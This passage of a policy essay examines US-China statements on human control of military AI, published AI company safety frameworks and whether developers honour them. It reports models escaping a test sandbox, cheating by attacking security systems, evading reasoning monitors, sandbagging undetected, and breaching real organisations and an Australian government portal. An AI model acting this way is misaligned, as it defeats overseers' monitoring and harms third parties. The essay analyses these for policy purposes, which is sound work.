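A weapon would meet all five criteria only if it killed anyone it found, ignored its owner's orders and changed in ways its owner had not foreseen. No general would want such a weapon, so China loses nothing by giving it up, and any weapon China might actually buy falls outside the definition. The American rule requires real weapons to go through tests and reviews, but it doesn't forbid any of them. The Department of Defense's summary of the directive adds that people who authorise or operate these weapons must act with "appropriate care", a term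 as flexible as "appropriate judgement".

Both policies also focus on weapons, but much military AI is software that suggests what to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. A House bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

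### From Lima to Shenzhen

The main strength of the November 2024 Lima statement is that the US and Chinese governments both published the same point about the same decision. According to Asia Financial, the White House added that the two leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That phrase resembles the wording of China's 2021 paper, which suggests the two sides worked on the wording together.

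The promise made at Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the early version of the Political Declaration covered every action critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. A government could keep that promise and still let AI interpret the radar data, estimate the chance that an attack was under way and recommend a response. A president or chairman with six minutes to respond would then control the decision only in a limited sense.

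The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026 do not match. Bessent described the understanding in a television interview the next day, and a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne quotes three versions from him. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). He also said that SI should not "be autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

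The first promise covers every military decision involving AI, including how to route a fuel truck. The second covers only major actions, but for as long as they last. The third covers only the launch, so the 200 drones would comply with it however they behaved afterwards. If the attack counted as major, they would probably break the second.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported none of the three. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on Xinhua's report, has Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Rediff (2026) prints a similar translation next to Bessent's words. Neither version mentions military decisions. Xi had said almost the same thing about AI development in general at the White House in September, according to DNA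 India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary also pledged more cooperation on AI. No agreed text on military decisions seems to be public. The two leaders may have agreed in private to everything Bessent described, or Xi may have repeated a familiar line that the Americans took as a military commitment. In a later dispute, China could deny having promised anything about "major military actions", and nothing it has published would contradict the denial.

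### What "major" and "involved" would have to mean

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. A rival could recognise a breach only if "major" referred to something it could see for itself, such as an attack on its territory, ships or aircraft. A threshold based on size would work less well, because a commander could divide one large operation into many small ones. Cyber operations would need their own rule, since the victim may not know who attacked, let alone whether a person gave the order.

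The word "involved" is harder to interpret. In the usual terms, as set out by Just Security, a human-in-the-loop system needs a person to authorise the action, while a human-on-the-loop system has a person who supervises and can step in. The AI-initiated systems foreseen in the Pentagon's April doctrine would comply with the Shenzhen understanding only if such supervision counts as involvement. The White House memorandum is closer to this looser meaning, since it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Xi's "human control" might mean the same or something much stricter.

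Even the strict meaning may require little of anyone, because a state could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike when that person had done little more than click. NOTUS reported that Claude, a model made by the American developer Anthropic, helped the US military carry out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If officers had spent two minutes approving each target, they would have needed about 33 hours of work, which two officers could finish within the day. Staff had probably planned many of the targets beforehand, so the rate doesn't show how carefully anyone examined them.

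A rival can observe the location and pace of strikes, but cannot tell from these who approved them. Early in the same war, an American strike hit a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site. Reporters could establish what the bomb had hit, but this did not show how far AI had influenced the choice of target or how long an officer had considered it. A workable definition of "involved" would have to specify an act that leaves a record, such as a named officer approving a particular set of targets before a stated time.

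### How analysts read the other side's papers

American specialists have tended to read Chinese statements as strategy. Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese military, described China's position as one of strategic ambiguity after its diplomats told the 2018 Geneva meeting that they wanted a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. They meant a ban on use, not development. She noted that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the same day. Her reading of the wording is persuasive, but large governments often do two things at once without a plan that connects them.

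According to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a CNAS report, Chinese officers studied the Pentagon's plans for AI closely, and their own early projects partly followed American ones. They also took military lessons from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. They thought it showed that AI might one day match human commanders at the kind of planning war requires, whereas an American or British engineer might have regarded it as a research result about a game.

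One Chinese officer in her report predicted a battlefield "singularity", when humans could no longer keep up with the speed of combat. The Pentagon's doctrine of April 2026 gives almost the same forecast and lists adversaries' progress as one reason for autonomy in American systems. An American reader could still take the Chinese officer's prediction as evidence that China means to remove humans from decisions. Analysts on each side can therefore quote the other's officers as proof that restraint would be dangerous, though they tend to see their own officers' forecasts as ordinary professional caution.

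This is close to the mistake that Soviet officers made about American missile silos. But the Soviet engineers assumed that Americans reasoned as they did, whereas here each side seems to treat the same reasoning as prudent at home and aggressive abroad. The Trump administration asserts in NSPM-11 that competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a CSET review of dozens of Chinese journal articles, gives reason to doubt such a general claim. It found Chinese defence experts worrying about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust the systems. But journal articles don't show what the military has been ordered to do, and an officer who worries about reliability may want better autonomous weapons rather than fewer.

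The accusation in NSPM-11 immediately follows a complaint that previous administrations had burdened the armed forces with "undue bureaucracy", so it looks like an argument to Americans for moving faster, and Chinese readers should be wary of treating it as an intelligence finding. Bessent was also speaking to an American business channel, and in the same interview called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and defended restrictions on chips. Chinese position papers also have an outside audience, since a call for major powers to give up "absolute military advantage" appeals to smaller states at the UN.

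NSPM-11 may reinforce these habits, because it orders American intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign AI policies "that pose a threat". An agency that follows the order literally will collect evidence of reckless Chinese practice. It has less reason to look for evidence of caution, such as a Chinese unit keeping a weapon out of service after a failed test, though such evidence could change American minds.

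### Multilateral statements

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first, very general call to action at The Hague. At Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control over nuclear decisions. China declined to endorse it, but two months later agreed with Biden on a narrower statement about human control over nuclear decisions. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

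China's refusal at Seoul evidently did not mean that it opposed human control of nuclear weapons. It may have objected to other parts of the text, or to a process organised by American allies. The American refusal in 2026 is also hard to interpret, because Trump's government has been wary of multilateral AI declarations, and a refusal carries little diplomatic risk when most of those present also stay out. The change in the American position between Seoul and A Coruña is more informative, since it shows how quickly an election can end a state's support for a declaration.

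The UN Secretary-General has also collected governments' written views, on autonomous weapons in 2024 and on military AI more widely in 2025. These submissions are useful for comparing vocabulary. They are weaker evidence than a doctrine seminar, because nobody can question the author and a ministry can submit a few pages of principles without consulting the units that would have to apply them.

### Whether an insincere state would have said the same

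An aggressive government could issue nearly all of these statements without changing its plans. It could renounce a weapon that nobody wants, promise whatever level of human judgement it considers appropriate, and endorse human control in general terms. A rival should therefore hardly change its view of a government that issues such statements.

One American statement is riskier for the speaker because a single well-documented case could disprove it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". An insincere government would have some reason to avoid such a claim in a country where auditors, reporters or engineers could expose it. But the claim may depend on a narrow definition of AI, because the navy's Phalanx guns have been able to track and fire at incoming missiles on their own for decades. It also describes only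 current practice and does not commit the Pentagon to continuing it.

The unannounced targeting doctrine and the GAO's findings are more believable than any of the declarations because nobody wrote them to impress Beijing, but most of what they reveal is not reassuring. China publishes no comparable audits and its officers' manuals seldom leak, so Chinese lapses stay hidden while American ones appear in the news. A Chinese reader who forgets this could easily conclude that the American armed forces are more careless than China's. An American reader could make the opposite mistake of assuming that what China hides must be worse.

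Congress could make some of the American promises harder to abandon. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee completed a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft covers how the armed forces use weapons as well as how they design them, and would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. "Appropriate" would be as vague in a statute as it is in the directive. The draft's nuclear clause is firmer. It would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to deploy a nuclear weapon, and a president could not rescind it by memorandum, as Trump did with the 2024 guidance.

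## Published safety frameworks as information for a foreign government

AI companies publish more about how they test their models than either government does about its military systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets out which dangers the company tests for, which results require extra precautions, and who decides whether to release a model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have similar rules, which the industry calls safety frameworks. The companies wrote them for regulators, customers and their own staff, but Chinese officials can download them too.

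### From a named risk to a system card

OpenAI applied its framework to GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. The framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could cause such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyber attacks, and speeding up AI research. It leaves out political persuasion, which it handles under other policies, because it thinks the risk does not fit its criteria for severe harm.

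Each tracked capability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when told only the general aim.

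OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two stages of testing. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. If those tests are not enough, experts examine the model more closely. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well on that too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened web browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and found a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

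An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews such results and recommends a response. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

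A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. These safeguards must address both malicious users and a model that misbehaves without being asked. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters in addition to the model's own refusals. In another test, the models were given very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

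The last step is publication. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card and a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning, and the summary reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes could, and it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected.

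For a Critical model, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI itself specifies the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough, so it also decides when the halt ends. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until the 28th. A foreign government could see that the rule affected the company's work, even if it doubted that this was the full halt the framework describes.

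### Who makes companies publish

These frameworks began as voluntary documents. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* asked developers to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the matching safeguards were missing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but there was no penalty for breaking the promise. OpenAI (2025) published an account of its safety teams and committees just before the Paris summit.

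Legislators then turned much of this into law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks were a foundation for the main laws in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which those with the most powerful models give regulators a safety framework and, where necessary, publish a summary.

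California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 is a third state law of this kind.

Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a large AI developer, so other provisions may matter more. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. An executive who secretly departs from a published procedure therefore risks a report from staff who know about it and a lawsuit in which the state could demand internal documents.

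California's SB 53 allows a developer to revise its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. State AI laws may not last, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge them in court.

The safety framework that the law covers may also not be a company's best-known one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU. The better-known Preparedness Framework is a separate document that sets out what OpenAI calls its own approach, and the company was rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic (2026) likewise describes its main policy as voluntary and uses other documents for legal requirements that differ from it. A foreign analyst who quotes a firm promise from a better-known document may therefore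 be quoting something that no regulator can directly enforce.

A legal duty makes a framework harder to break, but it also makes publishing one less informative. A company that published in 2023 showed some willingness to bind itself. Since January 2026, careless companies in California have had to publish too, so a reader can judge a company there only by what it writes and whether it complies.

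### The Chinese counterparts

One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance announced a separate set of safety commitments by 17 companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, and be more open about their safety measures. They did not have to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model.

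The closest Chinese equivalent to OpenAI's framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory. It sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, for dangers such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. An American engineer would recognise most of the dangers on the list. The framework is useful evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about, but the laboratory cannot stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from releasing a model.

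The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, is broader still, listing risks and countermeasures for the whole industry. The revision gives more attention to loss of control and to knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. The framework is guidance rather than law. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, adds a short provision on AI that covers ethics rules and risk monitoring.

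American developers disclose much more about particular models than Chinese developers do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, listed nine company policies with capability thresholds and eleven that covered the security of the models themselves. None came from a Chinese company. A reader in Washington can find out which dangers Chinese authorities recognise, but seldom how a particular Chinese model scored or which executive approved its release.

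As with the armed forces, a developer that publishes nothing about safety may still be careful. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required many companies to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer generative AI to the public. The assessments go to the regulator and are not published. A Chinese developer might therefore face a stricter check in some respects than an American one, yet have nothing to show a foreign government. But the checks have focused heavily on political content, so even the officials who read the assessments may learn little about cyber or biological risks.

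### What a foreign official finds in the American texts

Unlike OpenAI's framework, the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the danger.

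| Question | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI that improves AI | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What triggers a halt or delay? | A Critical capability before OpenAI has specified safeguards | Inadequate safety for a highly capable model, in certain competitive situations |
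| Does it cover models used only inside the company? | Yes, if they are a large advance | Yes, if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier models |
| Does it have a rule for military or government-only versions? | None in the main text | None |

Chinese secrecy could weaken an American company's promise to slow down. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match its most capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have good safety measures and its own fall short of them. A Chinese laboratory could count as one of those competitors. If the laboratory published too little for anyone to judge its safety, the second condition would not be met, and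 Anthropic would have no commitment to wait.

A related clause in OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Officials in Beijing can read both clauses as fair warning or as excuses prepared in advance.

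OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to disclose more about models they use only internally. OpenAI's framework covers internal agents that are a substantial advance, but the company promises public results only for "major deployments". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that, for the company's stronger models, automated systems monitor every training run and evaluation in which the model uses tools. These systems use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research. SB 53 also requires developers to send regular summaries of internal risks to California's emergency services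 office, but not to the public.

The larger gap in the published frameworks concerns versions made for governments. Suppose the Pentagon asked for a copy of Astra with its refusals removed, so that Pentagon specialists could attack foreign networks. OpenAI's framework covers significant changes to how it deploys a model, so the Safety Advisory Group would presumably review the request. One safeguard the framework allows is limiting access to trusted users. The Pentagon might well qualify, since the rules are mainly meant to prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists. OpenAI could then decide that this wasn't a major deployment and publish nothing, or publish a redacted summary.

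The officer responsible for Anthropic's safety policy checks that major contracts are consistent with it. But the company's Risk Reports cover publicly deployed models and certain internal ones, so they arguably don't cover a model supplied only to an army. The company can also redact whatever national security restrictions require. It now has to disclose that each redaction exists, so a foreign reader might learn that something was missing.

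The laws leave the same gap. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to OpenAI's framework, public testing stops at nuclear weapons risk, which the company handles in consultation with American officials because the research is partly classified. A Chinese analyst would value an account of those consultations more than almost anything in the published tests.

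### Writing sovereignty into the model

Developers write model specifications, sometimes called constitutions, that describe how a model should behave, and then train the model to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American models. The United States has already promised this respect, for example in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China, so the change would bring these company documents closer to a state's intentions. A model that had learned this principle would resist helping anyone overthrow or cripple a foreign state.

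In the modest version, officials could still get round the rule, but doing so would take effort and might leave witnesses. The government could also limit access to models without the rule, audit their use, and change the specification only through a public process, each of which would make a breach a little harder. In the ambitious version, every American model would always refuse, so the United States could not use AI in this way even if it wanted to.

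The ambitious version faces technical problems. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, as Astra's test results show. A government with its own copy would not even need to trick the model. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply remove its trained refusals. A rival would therefore have to confirm that nobody had altered the model since its inspection and, as with constrained weapons, that no other models existed without the rule.

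An American model might refuse to help plan attacks but still contribute to materials or robotics research that later produced a weapon used in an attack. Extending the refusal to such research would block a great deal of useful science. Since models increasingly help build their successors, each would also have to refuse to work on a new model that lacked the rule. Patell and Guest consider this dangerous in itself, because people need to be able to correct a model's goals, and the same technique could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

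Even a perfectly obedient model would need to know what sovereignty means. In the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States and China set out different positions on Taiwan. If an American officer asked a model to plan the defence of the island against a Chinese landing, Beijing would call the plan an attack on Chinese sovereignty and Washington would not. The model would have to follow somebody's interpretation, and Washington would hardly let its armed forces use a model that followed Beijing's. Governments can also describe an attack as the defence of someone else. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran this way.

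The modest version looks more useful, mainly because it would put a government's promise into a text that many engineers work with. But the signal would be weak, because companies and governments want models to follow their specifications anyway. A rival would learn very little from money spent on that goal unless Washington also declared publicly what the effort was for. The specifications also belong to private companies at present, so a sentence about sovereignty in one of them would express the company's view until the government adopted it in its own rules for military models.

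### Whether it helps that no rival was the audience

These documents, like the GAO's findings on the Pentagon, are more believable than a diplomatic note because nobody wrote them to impress a rival. OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep quiet about Astra's ability to evade monitoring, and a government testing Chinese reactions would not have chosen that fact to reassure Beijing. In Jervis's terms, a framework that changes a company's behaviour is closer to an index than to a signal, because a delayed training run or a restricted product is evidence of how the company works whether or not a rival is watching.

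This argument has limits because companies have other audiences to impress, and a claim to have built something dangerously capable can attract customers and investors as well as scare them. The texts also allude to rival states. Anthropic, for example, describes one of its thresholds in terms of research that could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". If companies or officials came to believe that Beijing relied on system cards, they would start to write with Beijing in mind, and the cards would lose some of their value as evidence.

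Chinese readers do follow published safety frameworks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* within a day of its publication on 18 November 2026. The summary included a new control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, but the headline, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, emphasised the danger, saying that OpenAI had revealed a model slipping out of control. Readers of the same disclosure can disagree about whether it makes the company look careful or reckless.

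The stronger objection is that these frameworks describe companies, while a rival wants to know about the state. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. On that view, Beijing can learn from Astra's test results what the American government could soon have. It can learn much less from the refusals and access limits, because the government may be able to obtain a version without them. The Pentagon has already awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A system card can therefore raise a rival's estimate of American capability without lowering its estimate of American aggression.

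OpenAI would publish almost the same safety framework whether or not the United States were planning to use AI to dominate China, because it would need to satisfy California's attorney general and its own customers either way. By Bayes' rule, the framework should therefore barely change Beijing's view of American intentions.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and kept its most dangerous functions from most customers. Knowing this could still change the mind of a Chinese official who believes that American laboratories release whatever they build. The official might conclude that the Americans are less likely to cause an accident, and that Chinese laboratories have a little more time for their own tests.

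## Whether developers follow the processes they publish

A Chinese official who is reassured by an American company's safety framework is assuming that the company follows it. Several research groups have tried to find out how far developers keep their promises, but they have mostly had to rely on what the developers publish about themselves.

### What the scores measure

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the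 whole team settled the rest.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven scored zero. But a company has good reasons not to describe its security in public, so a zero could mean either secrecy or neglect. Several companies also got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound only because their models produce neither. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the promises had changed any company's behaviour.

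The promise companies made at the Seoul summit was easier to check because it required them to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had done so and six had not. The six included Zhipu AI, Mistral (Europe's leading developer), and 01.AI and Minimax, two Chinese developers that made the promise later.

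Stelling and her colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, then scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This is a demanding standard for a young industry. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the frameworks, by the Emirati company G42, which came third. The most useful finding for a foreign reader is that many of the promises, such as a promise that a company "may consider" a pause, are so vague that no one can tell whether the company kept them. The researchers found one fairly clear breach, by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

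*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covers more than promises, reports that the average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which may explain part of the fall. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. IBM scored highest (Stanford University, 2025), although Wang and colleagues had given it only an average mark.

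Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. They could weight the indicators as they liked. One indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which has little to do with whether it keeps its commitments. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are truthful.

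| What the researchers scored | Companies | Best | Typical | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence of keeping the White House promises | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | 53% | Apple, 13% |
| Text of the frameworks published after Seoul | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Openness about flagship models, 2025 | 13 | IBM, in a top group at about 75 out of 100 | 40 | A bottom group at about 15 |
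| Safety practices, summer 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | About D+ | Mistral, F |

A company could raise most of these scores by publishing more, without changing its practices. It could also lose marks by not disclosing good work. A foreign ministry should therefore treat the scores as a guide to which companies publish checkable claims, and look elsewhere for evidence of what the companies do.

### A pledge that the company could rewrite

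According to GovAI, Anthropic called its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The policy was widely understood as a promise to stop if those safeguards fell short. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

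Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons. One is that the company's tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded hardly anyone. It also thought that a single company could not meet the strictest security standards, which are meant to stop the most capable state-backed thieves.

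The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar rules. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for its openness but thought it had broken promises people had relied on and had made future coordination between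 developers and governments harder. One commenter on Karnofsky's piece objected that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

The commenter's objection matters most to a rival state. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would reach capabilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without a pause, or something close to one, that might last years. So the pledge ended after 29 months, before the company had ever had to stop because of it. Moscow similarly dropped Brezhnev's promise not to use nuclear weapons first after losing the conventional superiority that had made the promise easy to keep.

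GovAI is more sympathetic. Its researchers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because Anthropic made that judgment itself and a crossing could trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause. This is a problem for self-binding in general. Patell and Guest argue for a penalty larger than the prize, but if the state that would bear the penalty also judges whether it is due, a larger penalty gives it more reason to judge dishonestly.

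The old policy did bind Anthropic in one respect. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. This required cooperation from many departments, including some with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to misuse without something like the policy. He is not a neutral witness, but the new filters did inconvenience customers, some of whom complained when harmless requests were blocked. A published rule may therefore work quite well when compliance is difficult but possible.

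Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had anything durable to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but neither has offered to go first. Their condition is that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

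Anthropic at least published its reasons for the change and a record of what was different. It has revised the policy four more times since. It also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers don't assess whether the results were safe, and a company can follow a sensible procedure and still cause harm.

### Tests that reached real organisations

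On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had misconfigured the tests, some of which dated back to April. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Between the two disclosures, the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

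The damage in this case came from testing what a model could do, which developers promise to do in their frameworks, so Anthropic had not abandoned a promise. A researcher working through a checklist would have given the company credit for running such tests. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic the highest grade of the nine companies, using evidence collected up to eight weeks before the disclosure.

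A rival cannot tell from these incidents how reliable the company's testing is. Three or four failures in thousands of tests would be a low rate, but one of them could still start a crisis if the organisation affected were a foreign ministry. Counting the incidents that developers admit is also a poor way to compare them, because the most candid organisation can look the most careless, as with the Pentagon's audits.

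### The delay in telling Canberra

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event and between ten days and nearly six weeks after finding out.

The time before August suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, since the company did not know what its agent had done. The later delay is harder to interpret. Staff may have needed time to establish what the agent had reached, lawyers may have slowed the disclosure, or managers may have dreaded making it. SB 53 covers reports to California and set no deadline for telling the Australian government.

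Australia, a close American ally, had reason to believe the intrusion was an accident, but China would have much less. If a Chinese ministry had found traces of an American system on its network in June, its security officials would probably have decided who was responsible long before an apology arrived in September. They might also have asked Washington in July whether an American system was involved. If American officials knew no more than OpenAI did, they could have denied it sincerely and been wrong. The later apology would then have made the denial look like a lie.

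### Pauses at a commercial price

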